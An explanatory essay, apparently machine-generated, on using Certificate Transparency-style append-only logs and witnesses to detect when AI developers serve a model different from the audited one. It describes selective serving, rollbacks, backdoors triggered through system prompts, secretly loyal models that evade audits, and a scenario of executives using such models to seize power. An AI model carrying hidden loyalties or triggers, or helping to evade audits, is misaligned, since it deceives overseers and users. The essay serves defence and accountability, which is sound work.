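# Transparency logs for AI model releases

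## The problem of one model for auditors and another for users

A transparency log is a public list that its operator can add to, but whose entries nobody can secretly alter or remove. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose falsely issued certificates, the files used to verify a website's identity. A similar log could hold a short fingerprint of every AI model a developer releases. In principle, outsiders could then notice when a company shows auditors one model and runs another for users.

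Suppose a company trains a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude. Before release, it lets an outside auditor, such as a government institute or a specialist firm, test the model for a few weeks. The auditor writes a report on, say, whether the model will help someone build a weapon, and the company publishes it. A month later, millions of people type questions into an app that carries the same model's name. Nothing in the answers shows whether the audited model produced them, and the auditor, whose access may have ended by then, can hardly tell either. Statistical tests on the answers can give some evidence, but otherwise people have to take the company's word that the app uses the audited model.

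A language model consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers save the weights many times during and after training, and each saved set is a checkpoint. Our auditor tested one checkpoint, whether she had a copy of the file or only sent questions to a server running it. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download and examine them. The developer of a closed model does not publish its weights, so users never have the file and reach the model through servers that the company or a cloud partner controls.

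A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used function SHA-256 takes a file of any size and returns 32 bytes, always the same ones for the same file. Changing the last digit of one weight produces an entirely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Two people who each have a copy of a checkpoint can therefore confirm over the phone that the copies match by reading out the 64 characters of the hash.

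A hash does not show who published it, so a company can add a digital signature. The signer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Software computes a signature from the secret key and a message, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. A valid signature on the statement "version 4.1 has this hash" shows that someone with the company's secret key made the statement and that nobody has changed it since. It does not show that the statement is true or stop the same person from signing a different statement for a different reader.

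Matching hashes show that the served weights are the same as the audited weights, but not that they are safe. Assessing safety is the audit's role, and audits miss things. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to favour one politician under narrow conditions, and audits that relied on questioning the models mostly failed to find this loyalty. If a dangerous model passes its audit and the same weights are served, the hashes will still match. The comparison only ensures that the audit's findings, right or wrong, apply to the weights people use.

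### Four forms of model substitution

Model substitution means serving a different model from the one reviewed or advertised. There are at least four ways to do it, and a check that catches one can easily miss another.

The simplest form of this problem is the *swap after review*. An auditor tests a cautious model in March, and in April the company replaces it with a further-trained version that has the same name but is less likely to refuse requests. Every user now gets a checkpoint that no auditor has seen. The company need not have a bad motive, since developers often retrain their models and a small update may seem too minor for a new audit. Hashes handle this case well if someone outside the company can get a trustworthy hash of the model running on the servers.

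In *selective serving*, a developer gives most users the reviewed model and a chosen few a different one. For example, one ministry's accounts might get a version that inserts subtle flaws into the software it writes, while journalists, the general public and the auditor's own test accounts get the clean version. Spot checks do little to detect this, because the checker is unlikely to be among the targets.

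Providers can also have legitimate reasons to serve different models to different people, which makes deceptive substitution harder to identify. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that ChatGPT would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reposted by Willison (2025) that the switch happens message by message and that ChatGPT will name the active model when asked. OpenAI had therefore disclosed the practice, but users who want to know which model is answering have to ask, and the reply comes from the service they are trying to check.

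*Rollback* is a return to an older checkpoint. Suppose version 4.0 passed its review, users then found a way past its safeguards, and the company fixed the flaw in version 4.1, which an auditor also reviewed. An engineer who puts 4.0 back on some of the servers, to save money or for worse reasons, brings the flaw back. Checking only whether the served hash appears in the log won't catch this, because 4.0 was reviewed and its hash was published. The check also needs to establish whether that hash is the one that should be in service today.

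A *change outside the weights* leaves the checkpoint alone but alters something else that shapes the answers, often the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of each user's message). For example, in May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). xAI blamed an unauthorised modification to the system prompt. If that account is right, a hash of Grok's weights would have been the same before, during and after the incident.

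The problem can arise even when auditors and users have the same weights. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on covert tampering with AI models, points out that a malicious system prompt could contain the password for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays dormant in the weights until a trigger activates it. An auditor who tested the weights without the password might see nothing wrong with them.

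### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

A well-documented case of evaluators and users getting different versions of a model involved a leaderboard rather than a safety audit. On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), gave a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The score, which put Maverick in second place, came from what the announcement called "an experimental chat version", a different model from the one Meta offered for download.

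LMArena responded within days, in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes. It released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons for public inspection and said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also promised to add the downloadable version to the site and revise its rules. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) quotes a Meta spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, who said that the company experiments "with all types of custom variants" and described the entry as a chat-optimised version that "also performs well on LMArena".

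The comparisons that LMArena released showed consistently longer and more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). When LMArena ranked the downloadable version, it placed around 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. That is a large drop, though LMArena ranks models by which answers people like to read.

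Meta had disclosed the difference in a few words, and The Verge judged that the company had not explicitly broken LMArena's rules. It would be a stretch to call this deception of an auditor, but for a short while evaluators and the public had different models under nearly the same name, and readers had to study the small print to find out. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, complained to The Verge: "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on."

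The site, now called Arena, has since tightened its policy. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, requires a provider that lists a model on the leaderboard before its public release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can re-evaluate it. The policy does not ask for a hash or explain how Arena would discover a difference. For a model with open weights, a hash published before the voting would let anyone check the released weights against it. Even then, the provider could run one checkpoint during the voting and publish the hash of another, so someone would still have to verify that the machine that produced the answers was running the hashed checkpoint.

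### Leaders and insiders

How much a log can do depends heavily on who makes the substitution. It may be the company's leaders, meaning a chief executive or a small group who control the signing keys and the servers, or it may be an insider who acts without the company's knowledge. A foreign intelligence service that recruits an employee, or steals an employee's password, also counts as an insider here. Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the most likely attackers on the integrity of AI models and insiders as moderately likely, and they note that the two categories overlap.

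An engineer could replace the released checkpoint with one he has trained without approval. His employer can catch him by hashing the model that runs on its machines and comparing the result with a reference hash. But if the reference is in an internal database that the engineer can edit, he can change that too. If it is in a public record, outsiders hold copies and would notice the change. He could try to enter his own checkpoint as a new release, but his colleagues can also read the entry, and one of them may well ask who approved it. A company therefore has a selfish reason to keep a public record, because it protects the company from its own staff and, after an incident, is evidence of which releases the company had authorised.

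xAI could have used that kind of evidence in May 2025. The company said that someone had "circumvented" its review process for prompt changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. Outsiders had to take this on trust, because a rogue employee and an order from above would have looked the same to them. With a public record of approved prompts already in place, xAI could have pointed to the absence of an entry for the offending one. It seems to have drawn a similar conclusion itself. According to IT-Online, its remedies included publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change.

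In July 2025, not long after xAI published Grok's instructions on GitHub, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed a directive from the instructions. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that the changes to Grok appeared to have encouraged it to reproduce toxic content. A public record lets people see a bad instruction, but it cannot stop a company from writing one. A GitHub page is also not quite a transparency log, because its owner can rewrite the page's history.

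Leaders are much harder to hold to account. They can sign whatever they like, so a signature made with the company's key shows the public only what they chose to state. They can also publish the audited hash while the servers run a different model. Banerjee and Aarne observe that senior leaders often have the authority to override security controls, can justify unusual access as a business need, and may influence the company's internal reviews. They cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as examples of what can happen when power is concentrated without accountability. Volkswagen is the closest parallel to model substitution, because the software in its diesel cars detected the official emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only during the test.

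A public record by itself only gives outsiders a permanent account of what a company's leaders claimed and when. If the company tells an auditor in March that the release has a certain hash, it cannot quietly tell a customer something else in June. This is useful, but it does not show what the servers are running. To know that, outsiders need evidence that the leaders cannot fabricate.

### Secret loyalties and the concentration of power

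A substituted chatbot that flatters its users is a consumer problem, but substitution is more serious once governments and armies depend on AI systems. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, examines the gravest version, in which a very small group could use advanced AI to seize power. Secret loyalties are one of three routes it describes. A secretly loyal system appears to serve the institution that runs it while working for somebody else. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, defines the idea similarly and calls the beneficiary the principal. Operators, auditors and users are unaware of the loyalty.

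Forethought considers an executive at a leading AI company the most likely principal. In its scenario, a chief executive replaces employees with obedient AI systems and orders those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation does the same to its successors, and eventually loyal systems reach the military. Forethought assumes AI far more capable than what existed when it published the report in April 2025. It judged that giving a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing would have been very difficult then, because it took a lot of technical work, but expected the automation of AI research to make this much easier.

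The report relies heavily on audits and calls for auditors to have comprehensive access to a model's internals and training data, and ideally to the training code. Model substitution can bypass these audits. Hiding a loyalty from an auditor with that much access may be technically hard, but giving the auditor a clean checkpoint and serving a different one takes very little skill if nobody can compare the two. With selective serving, the plotter could even limit the disloyal version to the one ministry where it matters, keeping it from nearly everyone who might discover it by chance.

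Both reports recommend hashes as part of the answer. Forethought advises developers to hash a model immediately after training, save the hash in "multiple safe places", and check regularly that the model still matches it. This catches later tampering, but not a loyalty that someone trained into the model before the developer hashed it.

Banerjee and Aarne want developers to verify periodically that the models they serve match reference hashes, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. They would require several people to approve any deployment beforehand, and someone independent to confirm that the deployed model matches an authorised checkpoint. They also propose that NIST, the US standards agency, write voluntary standards for both the weights and the system prompt, including a way to prove to users that they are getting the version and prompt the company claims. They concede that comparing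 hashes works poorly during training, when the weights change too often to provide a stable reference. Their main concern, ahead of model swaps, is the poisoning of training data, which comparing hashes does not address.

Much then depends on who keeps the reference hash. A few copies in places a rogue engineer cannot reach may be enough to protect against him. But if the company controls every copy, its leaders can replace the reference along with the model. If auditors and customers rely on the company's signature to trust the reference, its leaders can sign two references and show one to the auditor and the other to the customer. They would find out only if they compared their references or both read from the same public list.

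## How a public append-only log works

Certificate authorities are organisations that vouch for websites. When a browser connects to google.com, the server sends a certificate in which an authority states that a certain public key belongs to google.com. Each browser comes with a list of trusted authorities, any of which can issue a certificate for any site. In 2011 nobody kept a complete public list of issued certificates, so a site's owner could not tell whether some authority had also vouched for an impostor.

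### The DigiNotar breach

In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued certificates for sites whose owners had not requested them. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* reports 531 false certificates for 344 domain names. The sites included Google and Skype, according to *Analysis of 'Operation Black Tulip'* by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

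The worst of the false certificates, issued on 10 July, covered every subdomain of google.com, including Gmail's. A false certificate does little harm unless the attacker can also divert traffic meant for the real site. Mikko (2011) explained in *DigiNotar Hacked by Black.Spook and Iranian Hackers*, on the blog of the security firm F-Secure, that a government or a rogue internet provider can do that to the people on its own network. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated the breach, found that the attackers used the certificate for weeks against about 300,000 people, almost all in Iran.

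DigiNotar believed by the end of July that it had contained the intrusion. On 28 August someone publicly posted the contents of the Google certificate, which DigiNotar had still not revoked. Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether, which effectively put it out of business. They did so only because someone happened to find the certificate. Google's engineers in California could have visited their own site every day that summer and received the genuine certificate each time, much as an auditor's test account gets the clean model under selective serving.

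### From issuance to the browser's check

A team led by Google responded with a system called Certificate Transparency. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013) set out the original design in *Certificate Transparency*, which engineers usually call RFC 6962 after its number in the internet's series of technical documents. The system aims to ensure that any certificate a browser accepts is also in a public log, where the site's owner can find it. It does not stop an authority from issuing a false certificate.

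Suppose the owner of example.org wants a certificate. The usual process has six steps:

1. She applies to an authority, which checks that she controls the domain.
2. The authority signs a precertificate. This has the contents of the planned certificate plus a "poison" marker that makes browsers refuse it, so nobody can use it in place of the real one. Under RFC 6962, signing a false precertificate counts as issuing a false certificate.
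3. The authority sends the precertificate to two or more logs. Each log server checks that it comes from a recognised authority, which keeps out spam, and immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT). This is the log operator's signed promise to add the entry within a fixed period, the maximum merge delay.
4. The authority removes the poison marker, inserts the SCTs and signs the final certificate, which the owner installs on her server.
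5. When somebody visits the site, the browser checks the authority's signature on the certificate and then the log operators' signatures on the SCTs.
6. Meanwhile, each operator adds the entry to its log. The owner, or a monitoring service that works for her, reads the new entries and looks for any example.org certificate that she did not request.

In the fifth step, the browser relies on the log's promise to include the certificate instead of contacting the log, because waiting for a third party to answer would slow down every connection. A false certificate can therefore work for a time before anyone can find it in the log. This delay is conventionally 24 hours, according to Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*. The harm can last longer if the domain's owner does not check the log.

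A log operator could also break the promise. To detect this, somebody has to take an SCT and ask the operator for evidence that the entry is now in the log. If the operator has none, the SCT proves the breach because it carries the operator's signature. Browsers cannot ask about every certificate they receive without revealing to the operator which sites a person visits. Laurie and colleagues suggest asking through a trusted third party or requesting evidence for a batch of certificates.

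Under these rules, DigiNotar's intruder would have had to either submit the google.com certificate to the logs, where Google could have found it within a day, or leave it out, in which case browsers that required an SCT would have rejected it.

### A Merkle tree of eight entries

A log operator arranges the entries in a Merkle tree so that other people don't have to trust the operator not to edit entries, as they would with an ordinary database. A Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle introduced in his 1979 doctoral thesis, is a tree of hashes. The hash at the top, called the root, depends on every entry below it.

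Take a log with eight entries, d0 to d7. They could be certificates or statements about AI models, and the construction would be the same. The operator hashes each entry to get a leaf, hashes the leaves together in pairs, and then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. RFC 6962 gives these formulas:

```
leaf hash = SHA-256(0x00 || entry)
node hash = SHA-256(0x01 || left hash || right hash)
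```

The symbol || joins two strings of bytes end to end, and 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes with the values zero and one. With eight entries the tree looks like this, where h4-7, for example, is the hash that covers entries d4 to d7:

```
                    h0-7 (root)
               /                 \
           h0-3                   h4-7
          /    \                 /    \
      h0-1      h2-3         h4-5      h6-7
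      /  \      /  \         /  \      /  \
    h0   h1   h2   h3      h4   h5   h6   h7
```

If the operator changes one letter of d5, h5 changes, and so do h4-5, h4-7 and the root.

The prefixes prevent anyone from passing off a node's input as an entry. That input is two 32-byte hashes, or 64 bytes in all. Without the prefixes, a forger could present the 64 bytes of h0 and h1 as an entry, and its hash would be h0-1. By doing the same with the other pairs, the forger could produce a list of four meaningless entries with the same root as the real list of eight. With the prefixes, the input for an entry's hash always starts with a zero byte and the input for a node's hash with a one byte, so the two inputs are never the same.

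When the number of entries is not a power of two, the operator splits the list at the largest power of two smaller than the total. For example, six entries become a group of four and a group of two, and the root is the hash of h0-3 and h4-5.

At regular intervals, the operator publishes a signed tree head, which contains the time, the number of entries, the root hash and the operator's signature over all three. If no new entries have arrived, the operator has to sign the same root again with a new time, so that people can tell the log is still running.

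### The inclusion proof

An inclusion proof lets someone confirm that an entry is in the log without downloading the rest. Suppose a customer has a copy of d5 and a signed tree head for the eight entries. The log server sends her h4, h6-7 and h0-3, and she computes the other hashes on the path from d5 to the root:

```
h5   = SHA-256(0x00 || d5)
h4-5 = SHA-256(0x01 || h4 || h5)
h4-7 = SHA-256(0x01 || h4-5 || h6-7)
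h0-7 = SHA-256(0x01 || h0-3 || h4-7)
```

If her last result equals the root in the signed tree head, d5 is in the log, at the sixth position. She did not have to see any other entry or trust the server that sent the three hashes. To fake a proof for an entry not in the log, the operator would have to find hashes that combine with that entry to give the same root, and nobody knows a practical way to do that with SHA-256.

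The proof needs one hash for each level below the root, and doubling the number of entries adds only one level. In general, a proof for a log with N entries needs about log₂ N hashes (Cox, 2019, *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients*). Thirty hashes are enough for a billion entries, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. At 32 bytes each, those hashes take up 960 bytes, whereas Aas puts the storage for one section of an older log at between 7 and 10 terabytes.

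### The consistency proof

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in one version of the log, but the operator might remove it from the next. A consistency proof shows that a later version contains the earlier one unchanged.

Suppose the customer saved the signed tree head when the log had six entries, and the operator has since added d6 and d7. The server sends her h4-5, h6-7 and h0-3. She uses two of these hashes to recompute the old root and all three to compute the new one:

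```
old root = SHA-256(0x01 || h0-3 || h4-5)
h4-7     = SHA-256(0x01 || h4-5 || h6-7)
new root = SHA-256(0x01 || h0-3 || h4-7)
```

Both results must match the roots the operator signed. Because h0-3 and h4-5 go into both calculations, the first six entries must be the same in both versions, and in the same order. If the operator had rewritten d2, the new tree would have a different h0-3, and no single value of h0-3 would produce both roots. This proof is also small, needing at most 31 hashes for a log of a billion entries.

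In Cox's procedure, software that uses a log remembers the size and root of the latest version it has seen, and refuses any newer version without a valid consistency proof. An operator who shows the customer a false entry once therefore has to keep it in every version he shows her afterwards. He could still maintain two separate logs, each consistent, and show them to different people, which is called a split view. The customer cannot detect a split view with these proofs unless she compares tree heads with somebody else.

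### Four levels of verification

People who say they have "verified" a log may mean quite different things. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs*, an article for engineers who build and use such systems, distinguishes four levels of verification:

1. A particular entry is in the log.
2. The log has only grown since an earlier version.
3. Everyone sees the same entries.
4. The entries themselves contain no sign of wrongdoing.

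The inclusion proof covers the first level and the consistency proof the second. The third requires people to compare what they have seen. All three concern the operator's behaviour, and if somebody carries out these checks, nobody has to trust the operator. None of them tests whether an entry is true, and Transparency.dev notes that "Lies can also be recorded in logs." A false certificate for google.com, correctly logged, has a valid inclusion proof and passes every consistency check.

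The fourth level needs someone who knows the facts, which for certificates is the domain owner. For example, only Google can say for certain whether it requested a particular certificate. Transparency.dev compares an unread log to shop security cameras that nobody watches. The footage helps to reconstruct a theft afterwards, but someone watching live might catch the thief before he leaves.

Checking at this level also takes more data than the proofs do. A domain owner cannot rely on the log's search page, because the operator cannot prove that the results are complete and could omit a relevant certificate. She or her monitoring service has to download every entry and pick out the relevant ones.

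A log of AI models would have the same limits. The proofs could show that a developer's statement about a release is still in the log and unaltered, but not that the statement is true.

### How browsers enforce logging

Browser makers required certificate authorities to log their certificates. Laurie and colleagues had no power to do so, and an authority has little to gain by exposing its own mistakes. Google extended its logging requirement to ordinary types of website certificate in April 2018, according to DigiCert, a large certificate authority. Apple followed in October, according to Hardenize's *Certificate Transparency Policies Diverge with Apple's Update* (2021). *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (McPherrin, 2025), published by the non-profit certificate authority Let's Encrypt, reports that browsers now "generally reject" certificates that lack evidence of logging.

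Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* currently requires SCTs from at least two different logs for a certificate valid for up to 180 days, and from three for one with a longer life. At least two of the SCTs must come from different operators, so that one operator cannot hide a certificate by breaking its promise. At least one must come from a log that Chrome still accepts at the time of the visit. These rules apply to SCTs inside the certificate, which is how most sites deliver them.

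An unlogged certificate will "simply fail to validate", so visitors see a warning instead of the site. Google does not treat the certificate as an offence by the authority that issued it. The site's owner is penalized within seconds, without a regulator's investigation or a court ruling, and will soon complain to the certificate authority or find another one.

Even so, until recently an authority could leave a certificate out of the logs at a customer's request. The logs publish every entry in full, and DigiCert says some customers wanted an exception because their domain names would have revealed private information, such as an unannounced brand. DigiCert ended the option for public certificates on 1 June 2026 and now directs these customers to private certificates.

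The arrangement gives browser makers a lot of power. Under its *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*, Google decides which logs count in Chrome and can remove one "at any time, and for any reason". Google also does much of the checking. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes how Google's software continually tests whether approved logs are available, include the certificates their operators promised to include, and remain consistent. A copy of Chrome that has not received a fresh list of approved logs for 70 days stops requiring SCTs, since it may not recognise newer logs.

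On 3 December 2026, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities' keys based on P-256, a widely used type of digital signature. Ryan Hurst, who founded Google's own certificate authority, used the public logs to see how many sites this would affect. In *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (2026), he reports that about 23% of unexpired certificates depended on such a key, close to Google's figure of 25%. Before Certificate Transparency, an outsider could have made only a rough estimate. In *Where else does P-256 live?* (2026), Hurst attributes the short deadline partly to a browser maker's ability to set a date "and make it stick". Short certificate lifetimes and automatic renewal also make the deadline workable, because most sites will replace their old certificates before March without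 doing anything special.

### The move to tile-based logs

The mathematics behind the logs has hardly changed since 2013, but operators now store and publish them differently. Let's Encrypt now issues more certificates in a day than existed in total in 2013, according to Aas, and its original logs were costing it almost a million dollars a year. It kept them in large databases, and one test log failed when it reached the database's size limit. Monitors that tried to download everything could overload a log, and when operators limited the downloads, monitors took longer to find false certificates. Several important logs also failed to add entries within the promised 24 hours, a failure that can lead browser makers to stop trusting a log.

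In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda proposed a simpler design in which the operator publishes the tree as ordinary files called tiles, each with 256 hashes or entries. A complete tile never changes, so any web server or cache can distribute copies, and readers assemble proofs themselves from the tiles they need. The server also holds each submission briefly and adds it to the tree with others before returning the SCT, which removes the wait between the promise and the entry. Chrome's log policy now allows these logs a merge delay of at most one minute.

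The savings are large. McPherrin reports that Valsorda runs such a log on one server for about $10,000 a year. A log of AI model releases would have a tiny fraction of the entries, so cost is unlikely to be a serious obstacle. The log could also omit the promise, because a developer can wait a few seconds for a release to appear in the log before announcing it.

Google's Chrome began accepting tile-based logs in March 2025, provided that every certificate also had an SCT from a log of the original type. In November, DeBlasio (2025) proposed in *Discussion*, on behalf of the Chrome team, dropping that condition because several operators were running the new logs and many major monitors could read them. Chrome's current policy does not include it. Let's Encrypt had planned to shut down its original logs on 28 February 2026, and its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* page now lists only tile-based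 logs as operating.

### Merkle Tree Certificates

A larger change is under way because quantum computers could eventually break the signatures that websites use today. A P-256 signature takes up 64 bytes, while one from ML-DSA-44, a quantum-resistant standard, takes up about 2,420, according to Let's Encrypt in *A Post-Quantum Future for Let's Encrypt* (2026). A browser typically receives five signatures and two public keys when it opens a connection, some of them for the SCTs. Simply replacing them all with quantum-resistant versions would add so much data that a noticeable share of connections would fail.

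Merkle Tree Certificates avoid most of this by making the log part of the certificate. An authority puts a batch of certificates into a Merkle tree and signs the batch once. The browser receives the signed tree information in the background. When someone visits a site, the server needs to send only one public key, one signature and an inclusion proof, which together are smaller than today's certificates and SCTs. If the browser's tree information is out of date, the server can send a larger, self-contained certificate instead.

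Today an authority can issue a certificate first and log it later, or never. In the new design, a certificate has to be in a tree, and an inclusion proof shows that it is. An authority could in principle keep that tree to itself, so the mathematics alone does not quite support the statement in Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) that a certificate cannot exist outside a public tree. Chrome therefore plans to require self-contained certificates to carry a second signature from a mirror, a full copy of the log that a different organisation runs, according to DeBlasio's *Welcome to mtcs@, and what we hope MTCs will look like* (2026). DeBlasio adds that Google has struggled for years to find enough log capacity, because operators have few incentives to provide it, and that Google will at first expect every authority to run a mirror that the others can use.

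As of early December 2026, the system was close to launch but not in general use. Google said on 3 December that it was working with certificate authorities to make the certificates available "very early next year", that compatibility tests had begun, and that most other major browsers had announced support. Apple committed its own root program to the system in September, with rules that include three cosignatures and a seven-day validity period (Ivezic, 2026, *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI*). The internet company Cloudflare plans to issue the certificates from early 2027 (Zorz, 2026, *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*), and Let's Encrypt is also aiming for 2027. The specification, *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien et al., 2026), is still a draft.

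Existing logs have a related weakness. RFC 6962 requires operators to sign with either P-256 or RSA, and Google's December announcement does not mention the logs' keys. Anyone who could forge a log's signatures could produce a false SCT or a false tree head. The hashes would be unaffected, because SHA-256 does not depend on P-256. Under RFC 6962, an operator has to start a new log to change its key, which is tolerable for certificates that expire within months. A record of AI releases may have to remain credible for decades, so its operator would need a way to change keys without abandoning the log. This is fairly easy if the operator acts before anyone can forge the old signatures, because a new signature on the tree's latest root covers every earlier entry.

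## Split views and the witnesses who expose them

Inclusion and consistency proofs do not rule out a split view, in which an operator signs inconsistent tree heads and shows them to different people. Two signed tree heads are inconsistent if no single append-only log could have produced both. Either they have the same size and different roots, or the entries under the smaller one are not the first entries under the larger one. Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter (2018), in *Gossiping in CT*, call a split view a partitioning attack and point out that, in the extreme case, every reader could have a different log.

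Suppose a log has 100 entries when a company releases version 4.1 of its model, and the operator is in league with the company's leaders. He copies the log and adds a different entry to each copy:

```
auditor's copy:  entries 1-100, then "version 4.1 has hash A"
user's copy:     entries 1-100, then "version 4.1 has hash B"
```

Hash A belongs to the audited checkpoint and hash B to one that no auditor has tested. The operator signs a tree head for each copy of the log. The auditor receives an inclusion proof for hash A and a consistency proof from the 100-entry tree head she saved earlier. The user receives the same two kinds of proof for hash B. All four proofs are valid, because each copy extends the first 100 entries. Neither person can detect the fork alone, since an honest log would have produced the same kind of evidence.

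The operator then has to maintain both copies and never send anyone the wrong one. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* points out that a user who connects through a proxy even once may look like a different person and receive the auditor's copy. If the auditor and the user ever compare tree heads of the same size, they will have two different roots, both signed by the operator. The operator can explain that only by claiming that somebody stole the signing key. If the sizes differ, anyone with all the larger copy's entries can recompute the root at the smaller size and show that it does not match the smaller tree head.

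An honest operator's log can also fork, because signing keys do get stolen. A thief who had the key and controlled a victim's internet connection could show the victim a second version of the log without the operator's knowledge. In May 2020, DigiCert shut down one of its certificate logs because intruders might have obtained the signing key through flaws in Salt, a server-management program (DigiCert, 2020). DigiCert did not believe that anyone had misused the key.

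### One log that lists both hashes

An operator can also put both hashes in the same log. If entry 101 gives hash A for version 4.1 and entry 140 gives hash B for the same version, there is no split view, because everyone can read both entries. The second hash might belong to a compressed copy for cheaper chips, or to a model that the company swapped in after review and recorded publicly.

A witness is an independent party that signs a tree head only if it extends the last one it signed. Witnesses therefore don't catch a second hash logged for the same release, because the new entry extends the log like any other. Someone reading the entries has to notice the second hash and ask about it, though software can sometimes detect it. Transparency.dev gives the example of the log for packages in the Go programming language, where anyone can check that no version of a package has two hashes.

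Witnesses make reading the log worthwhile by ensuring that the auditor and the user have the same list. A company that wants to serve hash B must then either leave it out of the log or publish it where the auditor can find it.

### Comparing tree heads

The 2013 design for Certificate Transparency relied on gossip, in which browsers and other users of a log exchange tree heads and look for contradictions. Its authors left the method to a later document, as Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023) recounts. Nordberg and colleagues wrote that document for the IETF, the body that publishes internet standards, and described three methods:

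- A browser keeps the SCTs it receives from a website, which are the log operators' promises to include the certificate, and gives them back to the same site on a later visit. The site passes them to auditors. If an impostor supplied the SCTs, the real site receives the evidence once the interception ends.
- Browsers leave tree heads at the websites they visit and collect those that other browsers have left.
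- A browser sends its SCTs and tree heads directly to an auditor whom its user trusts.

Privacy complicated all three. An SCT identifies a website, so a browser cannot share it freely. A tree head does not, but a rare one can be used to track the browser that holds it. The draft therefore limits the exchange to recent tree heads from logs that do not issue them too often. An IETF reviewer found another leak, described in *AD Review*. If a browser received an SCT in one place and returned it from another without its user revisiting the site, it would link the two locations. The next version allowed this exchange only while the user was actually visiting the site.

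That version, from January 2018, was the last. The IETF lists the draft as expired and "Dead". According to Educated Guesswork, no browser was known to have implemented gossip, partly because browsers had no obvious way to find and contact each other. Apple's iMessage does use gossip to check its log of encryption keys. Gossip is easier there because users' devices already exchange messages.

Google chose to audit SCTs centrally. *Opt-in SCT Auditing* (Stark and Thompson, 2020) describes a design in which Chrome checks whether certificates are in the logs as promised. Since Chrome 90, users who choose enhanced protection have sent Google a sample of the SCTs they encounter (DeBlasio, 2021, *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing*). Google later extended the checks to users with default protection, using a lookup that reveals a certificate only if it seems to be missing from the logs. These checks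 can expose a fork because a certificate in the victim's version of a log will be missing from Google's version.

The samples are small, though. Most users will make few or no checks, and a browser with default protection can send at most three reports in its lifetime, as Thompson (2024) explained in *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*. Such sampling may well catch a false certificate that thousands of people receive, but it could easily miss one meant for a single ministry. Most browsers also never request inclusion proofs from logs, because doing so would compromise privacy, as Meiklejohn, DeBlasio and colleagues (2022) note in *SoK*.

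Gossip would be easier in a log of AI models. Everyone who uses version 4.1 looks up the same entry, so a lookup reveals little about the person who makes it. An auditor could publish a report that includes the tree head she saw, and any customer could then demand a consistency proof between that tree head and his own. But he would have to remember to ask for the proof, and by then he might have been using the wrong model for months.

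### Requiring several logs

Chrome requires SCTs from two different operators, so an attacker who wants to hide a false certificate needs a dishonest certificate authority and two dishonest logs, according to Educated Guesswork. In 2023 Chrome accepted logs from only six operators. Until April 2022 it also required one of the logs to be Google's, a rule made when there were very few operators. Google dropped the rule after it began auditing SCTs (Ristić, 2022, *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy*).

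In *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021), Andrew Ayer, who runs the certificate monitoring service Cert Spotter, gives a more mundane reason for requiring several logs. Logs break, and a certificate with SCTs from several of them keeps working when one fails.

A model developer could enter each release in three logs, and users' software could require an inclusion proof from all three. All three operators would then have to fork their logs to deceive a user. If the software instead accepted a proof from any one log, the extra logs would help during an outage but would also let an attacker choose the operator who is easiest to corrupt. Either way, each operator has to run a complete log, and monitors have to read all three.

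### How a witness works

Running a witness takes much less work than running a log. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a specification that Google and others follow, sets out these steps:

1. The log operator sends the witness a new signed tree head, the size of the last one that the witness signed, and a consistency proof between the two.
2. The witness checks the operator's signature against the public key it has on file for that log.
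3. It compares the stated old size with its own record. If they differ, it replies with the correct size so that the operator can try again.
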